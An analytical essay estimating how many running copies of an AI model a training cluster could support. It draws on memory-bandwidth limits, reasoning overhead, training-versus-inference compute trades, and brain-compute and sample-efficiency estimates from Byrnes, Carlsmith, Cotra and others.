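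Epoch AI calculates how long the arithmetic takes and how long moving the data takes, and assumes that the longer of the two sets the pace. It then adjusts this calculation to fit 111 real test runs. In the best fit, the GPUs reach 65% of their advertised arithmetic speed but only 30% of their advertised memory speed. The table divides the worldwide totals by the 48,000 racks of 72 GPUs that NVIDIA had sold by the end of 2025, and converts the result to copies running at 10 tokens per second.

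| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Worldwide output, tokens per second | Output per rack | Human-speed copies per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 420,000 | 42,000 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 125,000 | 12,500 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The number of copies is 40 times lower with the longest prompts than with the shortest. But Epoch AI assumes that the model reads the whole prompt anew for every request and then writes 1,000 tokens. A copy that worked continuously could keep its cache and avoid rereading everything. Kimi compresses its stored keys and values to about 35,000 bytes per token, roughly a fifth of what Llama 3 70B needs, so a context of 128,000 tokens takes about 4.5 GB. The older type of rack has room for nearly 2,900 such caches, and at 30% of its advertised memory speed, it could write about 12 tokens per second for each of them. A rack could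 therefore run nearly three times as many long-context copies as the table lists, as long as each copy keeps working on the same material.

*Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), a set of notes on the economics of running models, gives a separate estimate of about 128,000 tokens per second per rack. It assumes that a rack generates about 2,000 streams of text together, each at 64 tokens per second. The estimate is close to the middle row of the table, though the hardware and assumptions differ.

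Better software could recover part of the loss. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all at once, so the GPU loads the weights and caches less often. Epoch AI already includes this in its estimates and puts the overall gain at 1.6 to 2 times. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and Arora, 2025) trained small caches in advance to stand in for long documents, and raised throughput 26-fold without losing quality. That would help most when many copies consult the same documents, and less with the notes and half-finished work that each copy builds up for itself, because the developer has to train each cache before anyone can use it.

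Running copies faster than human speed also lowers the number that the hardware can run. Willison reports that Anthropic offered a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 at six times the normal price, and that its own teams had been using a version 2.5 times as fast. If the price reflects the hardware cost, a cluster in fast mode produces a sixth as many tokens in total. Because each copy uses tokens 2.5 times as fast, the cluster runs a fifteenth as many copies.

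### Long reasoning reduces the work per token

Since late 2024, developers have improved their models partly by having them write long chains of reasoning before they answer. The philosopher Toby Ord has applied this change to Amodei's estimate that the training hardware could run millions of copies. If developers reach a new level of ability by using 100 times as much compute on each task, rather than by training a larger model, the same hardware can do only 1% as many tasks. The first human-level systems might then cost more than the people they could replace, which would give researchers and governments some time to study them before they had large effects.

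The gap is even wider if one developer uses longer reasoning to reach the ability that another gets from more training. Ord uses a rule of thumb in which 10 times the compute per task is worth about 5 times the training compute, so 100 times the compute per task is worth about 25 times the training compute. Under the square-root rule, a cluster that did 25 times as much training in the same time could run five times as many copies of its model. The developer who relies on reasoning can therefore do about 1/500 as many tasks as the one who relies on training, although the second developer has to pay for a much bigger cluster.

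Long reasoning changes how much work a cluster gets done per token. It affects how many tokens the cluster can write per second only by making the caches larger. Cannell estimates that people think at roughly 9 tokens per second, or about 32,000 tokens an hour. If a model running at that speed needs 32,000 tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, one copy matches one person and no correction is necessary. If it needs 3.2 million, matching one worker takes the capacity of 100 copies. For many tasks the correction goes the other way. If a model needs only 1,000 tokens to write code that would take a person an hour, each copy does the work of about 30 people.

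The correction for reasoning depends on the task. Ord notes that extra reasoning helps most with tasks that have many steps or easily checked answers, as in mathematics and programming, and that users can choose how much reasoning to pay for on each task. A factor of 100 is plausible for the hardest problems but would be far too large for routine work.

Developers can also shift some computation from running a model to training it, by teaching the model to answer directly where it previously needed long reasoning. DeepMind did something similar with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. It repeatedly trained the program to predict the results of its own slow search without running the search. The trained program played at about the level of a human professional without search, with a rating of 3,055. With search its rating was 5,185, so the version without search captured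 only part of the ability.

### Trading training compute for running compute

Reasoning is one of several ways to trade compute between training a model and running it. Villalobos and Atkinson measured how far some of these trades can go. If the training time is fixed, each trade affects the number of copies by changing both the size of the cluster and the share of it that each copy uses, as training a small model on more data does.

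In one of Villalobos and Atkinson's examples, a developer cuts training compute by a factor of 10 by having a model write many attempts at a programming problem and keeping the best, which raises the compute needed to run the model about 32-fold. Together, these changes mean the training cluster can run about 320 times fewer copies at the same level of ability. Where a computer can check answers with little computation, Villalobos and Atkinson think developers could cut training compute by a factor of 1,000 in exchange for a millionfold increase in the compute needed to run the model. That would reduce the number of copies by a factor of a billion, so a cluster that could otherwise run 520,000 copies couldn't run even one at normal speed. They expect this trade to work only for a small class of tasks, such as coding problems and formal proofs.

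Pruning raises the number of copies by using more training compute to make the model smaller. The developer removes the weights that matter least, trains the model again, and repeats. Cutting a model to a tenth of its size this way takes about 4.5 times as much training compute. To finish training in the same time, the cluster would have to be about 4.5 times as large, so it could run about 45 times as many copies of the smaller model. Villalobos and Atkinson studied pruning in image models, and the largest ones they tested could shrink that far without getting worse.

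Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that, because of these trades, a company should use similar amounts of compute for training a model and for running it. Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for running. If ten times as much training compute lets it run the model with a tenth as much, it can provide the same service with 10 units for each, reducing its total from 101 units to 20.

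The trade between training and running compute can be unequal. If multiplying training compute by 10^β lets the company divide running compute by 10^α, the split that minimizes total compute gives a share α/(α + β) to training and β/(α + β) to running. With β = 1 and α = 2, a company with 300 units of compute should use 200 for training and 100 for running. One share would be ten times the other only if α were ten times β or a tenth of it, and Epoch AI finds no evidence of trades that unequal.

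If a company uses as much compute to run a model over its whole life as it used to train it, the training cluster could do all of that running in the time training took, assuming equal efficiency. For a model that took six months to train, that would be six months of work, or longer with the memory correction. Customers will therefore use many of the copies in the formula, and the company can't count on all of them being spare.

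Epoch AI acknowledges that the trade-offs between training compute and running compute may run out, that memory may limit running a model more than training it, and that companies can't predict demand well. Its argument is about what a company should do to minimise cost, so it is only indirect evidence of what companies actually do.

### Reinforcement learning already runs many copies

Developers now train leading models with reinforcement learning as well as on existing text. During reinforcement learning, the cluster already runs many copies of the unfinished model. The copies attempt tasks, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests, and another program scores the attempts.

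The calculated learning overhead of 4 for this kind of training applies only if the model learns from every token it writes. If the developer discards most attempts and the model learns from only a tenth of the tokens, the compute used for learning falls to an average of 0.6 FLOP per parameter for each token written, and the calculated overhead falls to 1.3.

Memory limits lower the overhead in a different way, because writing takes up a larger share of the cluster's time than of its arithmetic. At MatX's efficiencies of 10% for running the model and 70% for training it, writing a token takes as long as 20 FLOP per parameter would at full speed, and learning from it takes as long as about 8.6, so writing accounts for 70% of the time. When a model trained entirely this way stops learning, the cluster can run only about 1.4 times as many copies as it was already running. The developer would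 therefore have seen most of the full population at work before training finished.

Today's models are trained both on text and with reinforcement learning, so the share of compute each gets matters. StationLM's *Reiner Pope*, a summary of Pope's lecture, gives his argument that training on text, reinforcement learning and running the model for customers should each take about a third of the cost. Like Epoch AI's argument, Pope's is about the cheapest balance, and he did not measure any company's spending. If reinforcement learning does cost as much as training on text, the developer needs either twice as many chips as for text alone, which would double the number of copies, or twice as much time, which would leave it unchanged.

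### Reported use is not a copy count

Companies have published figures that look like numbers of copies, but a count of running agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) gives little idea of how much hardware they use, and none of how many more the company could run. Anthropic's figure for September 2026 is about 30,000 agents running at once on one internal platform. If each wrote 40 tokens per second without a break, together they would produce 1.2 million tokens per second. By Epoch AI's estimates for Kimi K2.6, three racks could do that with short prompts, while the longest prompts would require about 120 racks. An agent may also spend much of its time waiting for a program to finish, and may not do what a person would do in the same time.

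Token counts are easier to convert into numbers of copies. Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, and estimates that AI models wrote about 1 million of these per employee per day. Across all employees, that equals the output of about 100,000 copies each writing 10 tokens per second around the clock. Google has said it processes 1.2 billion tokens per second across all its products. If models write about a ninth of these and read the rest, as Epoch AI supposes, Google's output equals that of about 13 million copies at the same speed.

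These figures measure demand rather than the number of copies one cluster could run. They cover models of many sizes, some much smaller than the leading ones, running on chips that the company may never have used for training. Google's figure includes the short summaries at the top of its search results.

### A corrected range

AI companies don't publish how much text their leading models learn from. A cautious low figure is 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta reported for Llama 3 in 2024. For a high figure, StationLM gives Pope's estimate of 100 to 200 trillion tokens, which he infers from the economics of running models. The table below assumes six months of training, in line with Epoch AI's trend for spring 2026.

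| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in training | 15 trillion | 200 trillion |
| Simple copy count | 290,000 | 3.8 million |
| After reinforcement learning | 290,000 (no change) | 7.6 million (× 2) |
| After memory limits | 29,000 (÷ 10) | 2.5 million (÷ 3) |

This gives a range of about 30,000 to 2.5 million copies, each writing 10 tokens per second. A rough hardware-based estimate falls within that range. A training cluster with 50,000 of the GPUs Epoch AI used in its estimate would fill about 700 racks, which could run 8.7 million copies of Kimi K2.6 with 25,000-token prompts or about 700,000 with 128,000-token prompts. But Kimi is smaller than the leading models. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much for GPT-5.5 and guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit, which would make GPT-5.5 about four times as expensive to run. Dividing by four gives about 2.2 million copies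 of GPT-5.5 with the shorter prompts and 180,000 with the longer ones.

The range is the number of running copies. If a model needs ten times as many tokens as a person would use to think through the same task, those copies do the work of 3,000 to 250,000 people. If it needs a hundred times as many, they do the work of 300 to 25,000 people.

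## How much training does a human brain get?

A person can become a competent adult after about twenty years of experience. A person reading ten tokens per second would need 47,500 years to read the text that Meta used to train Llama 3. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person would need far less training compute, so its developer could train it on a much smaller cluster. No such general AI exists, and nobody knows how to build one. The brain is the only evidence that such efficient training is possible, so every estimate of the compute it would need is an inference from biology.

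### Twenty years of training for one year of work

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, estimated that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much compute as one year of that engineer's work. A brain runs at roughly the same rate all the time and learns as it runs, so twenty years of growing up takes about as much compute as twenty years of work. The equivalent ratio for AI is Karnofsky's several hundred million, which comes from a forecast of a future training run. If we take that ratio as 317 million, it is about 16 million times Byrnes's, a difference of about seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

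Both ratios are numbers of copy-years, and each is the product of the learning overhead and the years of experience:

| | Learning overhead | Experience | Copy-years in the training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 20-year-old engineer | 1 | 20 years | 20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 47,500 years | 143,000 |
| Karnofsky's future AI | 3 | 106 million years | 317 million |

The overhead for a person is 1 because a brain can't save computation by working without learning. The overhead therefore accounts for only a factor of 3, and experience accounts for the rest.

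The gap for existing models is four or five orders of magnitude. Llama 3's ratio is about 7,000 times the engineer's. For a model trained on 200 trillion tokens, the top of Pope's estimate for today's leading models, the ratio would be about 95,000 times the engineer's. The rest of the seven-order gap depends on the forecast that a general AI will need between 170 and 2,200 times as much experience as current models get.

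### How much compute does a brain use?

The ratio of 20 doesn't depend on how much compute a brain uses per second, because the same rate applies to both the training and the work. To calculate how much compute a lifetime of training would take on chips, we need to estimate that rate.

Byrnes starts from the brain's synapses, the connections through which neurons pass signals. There are about 10¹⁴ of them, and each carries between 0.1 and 1 signals per second on average. He allows one FLOP per signal and gets 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which he considers a very conservative upper limit. He guesses that a program using the brain's methods without imitating individual neurons might need a hundredth of that, but says he has no justification for that factor. An RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, can do about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. He thinks there is a 75% chance that one such PC could run a human-level AI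 at human speed, once people have spent a few years making the method efficient.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives a wider range. After consulting more than 30 experts, he found it plausible that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. Other methods tend to give higher numbers. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* includes an estimate of 9 × 10¹⁵ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷, based on how fast signals travel around the brain. *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near* (2021) disputes the claim that a brain needs at least 10²¹.

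Twenty years is 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, so the lifetime total is the FLOP/s needed to run a brain multiplied by that number. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), another essay by Byrnes, put the compute of a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which then cost about $200,000, and expected the price to fall to around $30,000 within five years. The estimates below use the 2025 price.

| Running cost of one brain | Compute for 20 years | Price in 2025 |
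|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s (bottom of Carlsmith's range) | 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP | $4,200 |
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s (Byrnes) | 6.3 × 10²² FLOP | $42,000 |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (Carlsmith's central figure) | 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP | $420,000 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (top of Carlsmith's range) | 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $42 million |

The commenter's total corresponds to about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is between Byrnes's figure and Carlsmith's central one. Meta used 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Llama 3 70B, equal to ten lifetimes at Carlsmith's central figure and a hundred at Byrnes's. Unless the brain's computation is near the top of the range, AI companies have for years been able to afford a lifetime of training.

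These estimates cover only arithmetic. Carlsmith assumes that the computer has all the memory and data connections it needs, and warns that one can't tell from his numbers which actual machines could match a brain. A reader of *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* accepted the estimate of 10¹⁴ signals per second but objected that only a few synapses are active at any moment, while GPUs are built to multiply large, full tables of numbers. Memory could also be a problem for the gaming PC. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 GB of information, but later became more comfortable with a limit of 100 GB, which is more than the 24 GB of memory on an RTX 4090, but he still stands by his probabilities.

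### Cotra's lifetime anchor

Cotra had already used a lifetime of brain activity as one of several starting points for her 2020 forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. She called it the lifetime anchor. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), also by Byrnes, sets out her calculation and his objections to it:

1. She took 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, from Carlsmith, as the running cost of a brain.
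2. She multiplied it by 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, to get 10²⁴ FLOP. In 2019 that much compute cost about $10 million.
3. She then multiplied by a range of factors centred on 1,000, because she expected AI to be less efficient than a brain. This gives about 10²⁷ FLOP.

She gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast, for two reasons. First, it didn't fit what researchers knew about neural networks. For it to be right, she thought, the AI would probably have to run on much less compute than a brain and learn from tasks that give feedback within about ten seconds. Running on so little compute would mean that engineers had designed something much more efficient than natural selection had. Learning from such short tasks seemed unlikely because many important skills involve long ones. Second, several companies could already have paid for such a training run, even with some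 allowance for inefficiency, and none had produced a transformative AI.

Byrnes answers both points by assuming that human intelligence depends on an undiscovered learning algorithm very different from today's neural networks. If so, we can't use results from neural networks to estimate how much data the algorithm would need, and no company could have used it, however much money it had. Given these assumptions, he thinks there is a more than 25% chance that training would cost less than $10 million. But he says he doesn't exactly believe the assumptions himself, so his case for giving the anchor more weight is conditional.

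Cotra's second reason has grown stronger as evidence about known methods. Training runs have passed 10²⁴ FLOP, and Llama 3 70B used six times that without becoming a general AI. This isn't evidence against a method that nobody has tried. The commenter who priced a lifetime at $200,000 argued that cheap compute also makes such a method easier to find, because researchers can now afford many experiments at that scale. But he put the chance of general AI within ten years at about 20% if progress with current methods stalls. When another commenter asked why the relevant amount should be one lifetime and not something closer to the whole of evolution, he agreed that both deserve some weight. If researchers keep running these cheap experiments and don't find the method, that is also evidence that it isn't easy to find.

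Only part of Cotra's factor of 1,000 would change the ratio of 20. If doing what a brain does in a second takes 1,000 times as much compute as Carlsmith estimates, training and running both take 1,000 times as much, and the ratio stays at 20. But if an AI needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person, the ratio rises to 20,000. Some of Cotra's evidence is about experience, since many models already learn from far more data than a person sees in a lifetime.

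She also compared human technology with its natural counterparts, using figures from a colleague's brief investigation. Human-made things typically use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to operate and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. She likened running a brain to operating a technology, and raising a brain to manufacturing one. At the middle of each range, an AI would be 100 times as expensive as a brain to run and 10,000 times as expensive to train, which would raise the ratio from 20 to 2,000.

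Byrnes rejects the comparison. He argues that an AI with the brain's learning algorithm should need about as much experience as a brain, so any inefficiency would be the same in training and in running. He also thinks that Cotra counts the inefficiency of chips twice, because Carlsmith had already converted the brain's activity into operations on a chip. His own guess for the factor is well below 1. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly or, far more slowly, by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator as it multiplies them. Carlsmith's estimates are closer to the compute needed for the simulation, but a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm could run it directly. This is a good argument about the compute needed to run an AI, but it holds only if people can understand the algorithm and it suits a GPU.

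### Why might people need so little training?

One explanation, which Byrnes attributes to Shulman, is that brains are undertrained because people die too soon. If we treat each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses as a parameter, the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter calls for 2 × 10¹⁵ training tokens, which would take about 6 million years at ten tokens per second. No early human could live that long, so humans evolved large brains that learn a lot from a short life.

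Larger networks do need less data to reach the same performance, but the saving is limited. The DeepMind researchers who found the Chinchilla rule described a language model's prediction error with the equation

error = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel points out that the two fractions simply add together. Making the model infinitely large removes the first fraction. The developer can then use less data until the second fraction has grown by the same amount, which leaves the error unchanged.

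For a model that makes the best use of its compute, the first fraction is β/α times the second. The amount of data can therefore fall by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

DeepMind's values were about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, which gives 8.5. Patel rounds this to 10. The equation gives about 12 for Llama 3 70B, which has fewer parameters for its data than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens of language before adulthood. Llama 3 learned from 75,000 times as many. If the equation holds for networks as large as the brain, size accounts for about one of the nearly five orders of magnitude of that difference.

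The total amount of compute is also evidence against Shulman's explanation. A network that is too large for its data uses compute inefficiently, so it should need more than a well-balanced model of the same ability. Yet by Byrnes's or Carlsmith's central estimate of the compute needed to run a brain, a person's lifetime takes only a hundredth or a tenth, respectively, of the compute Meta used to train Llama 3 70B, a model that couldn't do an engineer's job. The explanation is more plausible if a brain needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, because a lifetime would then take ten times as much compute as training Llama 3 70B did.

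Byrnes thinks there is some truth in the undertraining story but doubts that it is most of the explanation. He doesn't think the brain's memory is large enough to need millions of years of training. This objection is weaker now that he has raised his estimate of how much a brain stores. A reader had reminded him of Kim Peek, who was said to have memorised at least 9,000 books, and he had come to accept that a network learns better with much more capacity than it ends up using. His other objections are that the Chinchilla rule may not apply to brains and that people's skills level off. A brain that had received a few millionths of its ideal training should still be improving quickly at twenty or thirty, though ageing makes this hard to test.

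In *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting*, the essayist Gwern proposes that brains are extremely large networks that make very big adjustments as they learn. Such a network would perform badly until late in training and memorise little, but its final solutions would generalise well. Gwern is proposing an experiment on artificial networks, and the idea would get around Patel's limit only if such training follows a different equation from DeepMind's.

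Patel argues against another explanation, that evolution did much of the training and counting one lifetime leaves most of it out. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of up to two bits each, or 750 MB in total. The weights of Llama 3 70B take up 70 GB at one byte each, more than 90 times as much. Patel concludes that evolution can't have passed on anything like a trained model. It could have passed on the brain's layout, the settings of its learning process and the drives that determine what a child finds rewarding. He adds that people also learn quickly when evolution can't have prepared them, as when an experienced programmer learns another programming language without needing a hundred teachers.

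Evolution is more like the research that leads to a training method than like a training run. Repeating that research by brute force could take an enormous amount of compute, but once developers had the method, each training run could still be short, as each child's learning is.

Byrnes thinks brains and language models use different learning algorithms, although he says he mostly wants to shrug at the difference. He notes in *Foom & Doom 1* that transformers and an older type of network already improve at different rates as compute increases, so a very different algorithm could differ much more. A commenter replied that several newer alternatives perform about as well as transformers but no better, which suggests they all share some limit. Another answered that the limit might apply to the whole approach. The case for a different algorithm rests largely on objections to the other explanations.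 Size seems to save too little data, and the genome has too little room. These objections don't establish what the algorithm is or how well it would run on chips.

### Is the difference in data real?

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, argues that most of the difference in how much data people and AI need to learn comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, but has already spent nearly two decades learning how objects and people move, while the driving software usually used for comparison starts from nothing. The post cites an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), who changed the graphics of a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise objects such as ladders and monsters. Players finished the game in under two minutes with the original graphics but took more than twenty with the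 altered ones.

The post also counts what children see. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, but the eyes send the brain about 10 million bits per second. By age twelve, this visual input adds up to roughly 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text. Patel instead puts everything a person senses before adulthood at tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, far less than a leading model's training data. The estimates differ by a factor of at least several hundred because there is no agreed way to convert sight into tokens.

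Patel and Byrnes both doubt that this sensory data explains human intelligence. Byrnes roughly estimates that more than 99% of it is visual, so people born blind miss nearly all of it, yet they are just as intelligent as everyone else. He says deafblind people are too. This is strong evidence that people don't need that much information to develop general intelligence.

Experience is measured in time here, so the number of bits or tokens in a childhood doesn't affect the number of copies. A sighted child and a blind one both reach adulthood after about twenty years. The number of copies does depend on whether a machine could learn as much from those years, and Byrnes's reply to the post proposes a fair test of this. An existing general-purpose algorithm would get the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, followed by 30 hours of driving lessons. Byrnes argues that if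 it could then drive as well as a person, somebody would have done this already, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

The post's author agrees that some algorithmic ideas are missing but disagrees that the approach would be easy. The resulting AI might be too big for a car's computer, which can only hold a network less than a thousandth the size of a brain. The author gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, but nobody has run either test.

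AI can now learn from much less data in some settings. According to the post, EfficientZero V2, a 2024 system that plans by predicting the results of its actions, beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each. On Private Eye, one of the other games, it scored 100 points, while people scored about 70,000. Dreamer 4 (2025) learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without playing the game during training. Earlier systems had used 100 times as much data.

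The gains with text have been smaller. Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write new documents related to those it already had, and added them to its training data. This gave up to 60% of the improvement expected from 20 times as much original text. Lee and colleagues (2026) found that a model learned from ordinary text about 1.5 times as fast if it was first trained on patterns generated by simple rules. These improvements are useful but far smaller than a factor of 75,000.

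Most of these methods save data by using more compute. Dreamer 4 trains inside its own model of the game, and EfficientZero V2 reuses old experience many times. According to the post, human-like learning is likely to require the same kind of extra computation, so training a general AI will probably take at least 1,000 times as much compute as the best gaming GPU can provide.

That extra work counts as experience in the copy-count formula because the model has to process everything it rehearses or imagines. Byrnes makes a similar point about AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing 40 million games against itself. He argues that even if it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could imagine the rest, the 40 million would still be essential to understanding how it learned. If an AI with twenty years of real experience rehearsed each hour 1,000 times, its training would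 take about 20,000 copy-years.

People rehearse too, but someone replaying yesterday's conversation mostly isn't paying attention to anything new, so the rehearsal takes up part of the twenty years. One commenter suggested that the brain might also run unconscious simulations much faster than real time, which Byrnes finds implausible. If it does, the same neurons carry them out, so the compute needed to run the brain already includes them.

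## How many copies does a brain-efficient training run leave?

If an AI learned as much from twenty years of experience as a person does, its training hardware could run 20 copies of it after a year-long training run, or about 520 after a two-week one. The number of copies is the learning overhead, which is 1 for a brain, times the years of experience, divided by the training time in years. The table starts from an overhead of 1 and twenty years of experience, and each of the last two columns changes one of these numbers.

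| Training time | 20 years, overhead 1 | 20 years, overhead 3 | 10 years, overhead 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1 | 3 | 1, at half speed |
| 5 years | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| 1 year | 20 | 60 | 10 |
| 6 months | 40 | 120 | 20 |
| 10 weeks | 100 | 310 | 50 |
| 2 weeks | 520 | 1,600 | 260 |

With an overhead of 1, the number of copies equals the speed of training relative to a human life. Training an AI 100 times as fast as a child grows up requires chips that can do the thinking of 100 people at once. The developer still has those chips when training ends, and can use them to run 100 copies.

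The computing power a copy needs affects the price of the cluster but not the number of copies. Training in two weeks takes about 5 H100s at full speed if a copy needs 10¹³ FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, and about 52,000 if it needs 10¹⁷, the top. Either cluster can run 520 copies. If they run around the clock, 520 copies work as many hours as about 2,200 people with 40-hour weeks.

An overhead of 3 would apply if the AI needed something like a language model's backward pass to learn, and the developer switched learning off after training. The 1,600 copies would then be unable to learn on the job, which Byrnes considers essential for a general AI. Switching learning off might not save much anyway. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he suggests that a brain keeps track of a huge number of unlikely hypotheses in case later evidence supports one, and guesses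 that this takes up less than 1% of the signals between its neurons. A copy that stopped tracking these hypotheses would need almost as much arithmetic as before, although it might need much less memory.

Memory limits cut the number of language-model copies by a factor of 3 to 10. This correction may not apply to a brain-like AI that learned by experiencing events in order, because it would use its chips in much the same way during and after training.

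The length of the upbringing is uncertain too. People sleep for about a third of their lives, so an AI that could do without sleep might need only 13 years. Cotra allowed 30 years, which would give about 780 copies after two weeks of training. The training time matters much more, because it changes the number of copies by a factor of hundreds.

### Byrnes's ten chips

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects that people will eventually train a brain-like AI from scratch to adult level in perhaps a couple of weeks. He assumes training will be at least 100 times as fast as a human upbringing, because each copy might run faster than a person, many copies might learn at once, and an AI could skip a lot of what happens in a human childhood. Training on a single gaming GPU might take many months, but he expects researchers to use "ten H100s or whatever".

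These figures don't quite fit together if a copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the number Byrnes gives elsewhere. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the precision developers often use for training, so ten of them can run 100 copies. A hundred copies need a fifth of a year, or about ten weeks, to get through twenty years of experience. That matches the 100-fold speed-up but not the couple of weeks, which would take a factor of 520. To finish in two weeks, at least one of the other numbers has to change:

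| What changes | From | To | Copies afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of H100s | 10 | 52 | 520 |
| Running cost of one copy | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 1.9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s | 520 |
| Experience | 20 years | 3.8 years | 100 |

The compute needed to run each copy is the easiest figure to change, because Byrnes regards 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative upper limit. He also predicts in the essay that training a brain-like AI will take only a thousandth of the compute that developers used to train language models in 2022. His example is GPT-4, which took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the brain-like AI would take 2 × 10²². Ten H100s could perform that training in 23 days. Spread over twenty years of experience, the same compute comes to 3.2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, so the ten chips could run about 315 copies. On these assumptions his prediction is nearly consistent.

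Real chips would be slower. Meta's H100s averaged about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s while training Llama 3 70B. At that rate, if each copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, ten H100s could run only 27 copies, and an upbringing would take nearly nine months.

Training on the single gaming GPU requires a bolder assumption. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per copy, an RTX 4090 would run one copy slightly slower than a person and take 24 years to train it. To finish in nine months, it would have to run the equivalent of 27 copies, at about 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s each. That is less than a third of the lowest figure in Carlsmith's range, but above the 10¹² that Byrnes suggests without justification.

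Byrnes compares the eventual result to an army of a million John von Neumanns. Under these assumptions, ten H100s couldn't run a million copies, except perhaps at the lowest estimates of the compute each copy needs, so most of the copies would have to run on chips that weren't used for training.

### Cannell's thousand instances

Cannell expects developers to run brain-sized AIs on GPUs about a thousand at a time. By his estimate, a GPU can do about as much arithmetic as a brain but has only about a thousandth of the memory and memory speed. A developer therefore needs about 1,000 GPUs to hold one brain-sized model. Those GPUs can do the arithmetic for about 1,000 instances, which all use the same weights, so running one instance costs about as much as running a thousand. The cluster would draw about a megawatt.

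He estimates that 1,000 instances learning in parallel could get through a human lifetime of experience in about a month. Together they would accumulate 1,000 months, or about 83 years. If twenty years of experience were enough, the same cluster could finish in a little over a week. The formula gives 1,000 copies in both cases.

If the developer trains more slowly, taking a year to give the model twenty years of experience, the formula gives 20 copies. But if Cannell is right about memory, the smallest cluster that can hold the model can run 1,000. Training would use only about 2% of that cluster's arithmetic capacity. The formula counts only the capacity that training uses, so in this case it underestimates the number of copies by a factor of 50.

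Byrnes would expect a much smaller minimum. If an adult brain stores no more than 100 GB, two H100s could hold it, and at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per copy they could run about 20 copies. Cannell objects that we can't infer much about the size of an efficient program from how much information a brain stores, because a program that stores its knowledge very compactly usually has to do more arithmetic per lookup. Byrnes doubts that the brain uses its extra synapses to save arithmetic, because by his estimate GPT-3 does about ten times as much useful thinking per FLOP as the brain areas that handle language. Cannell estimates a much smaller gap and points out that the brain learned from far less text. The disagreement depends on how much GPT-3 has in common with those brain areas, and their estimates are too rough to settle that.

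A thousand instances of a language model can share one set of weights because the weights don't change while the model works. But if brain-like copies learn on the job by changing their weights, each copy that keeps its own memories needs its own set. Cannell's 1,000 GPUs would then hold only one mind. Ten H100s have 800 GB of memory, so they could hold eight separate minds of 100 GB each, even though they have enough computing power to run 100. A developer might get around this by storing only what each copy has learned since the copies diverged, or by merging what they learn into one set of weights.

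### Can copies pool what they learn?

Raising an AI hundreds of times as fast as a child would probably require many copies to share one upbringing. In a 2021 discussion with Byrnes, Gwern pointed out that AlphaZero learned its games in a few hours because hundreds or thousands of copies played at the same time, each at an ordinary speed. Byrnes replied by imagining ten copies of a mind like an eight-year-old's, each spending an hour on a different activity, such as reading a book about trucks, watching a television show about baking, or building a sandcastle in a virtual world. Byrnes asked whether the developer could then combine everything the copies had learned into one model, and whether that model would be as good as one that had done all ten activities in turn.

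Gwern argued that the lack of any animal that learns this way isn't evidence against it, because animals can't split and merge, even if their way of learning would allow it. He also found it hard to see how more experience at once could fail to help. As an extreme example, he cited an image-recognition network that used all its training data at every step and learned in 3,000 steps, compared with 117,000 smaller steps for the usual method. With unlimited hardware, that could cut the training time by a factor of 39, although it would take more computation in total.

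Byrnes agreed that parallel learning would help but didn't know how much. It might reduce thirty years to fifteen, five, or two. Some learning has to happen in order, since nobody can learn advanced algebra before multiplication.

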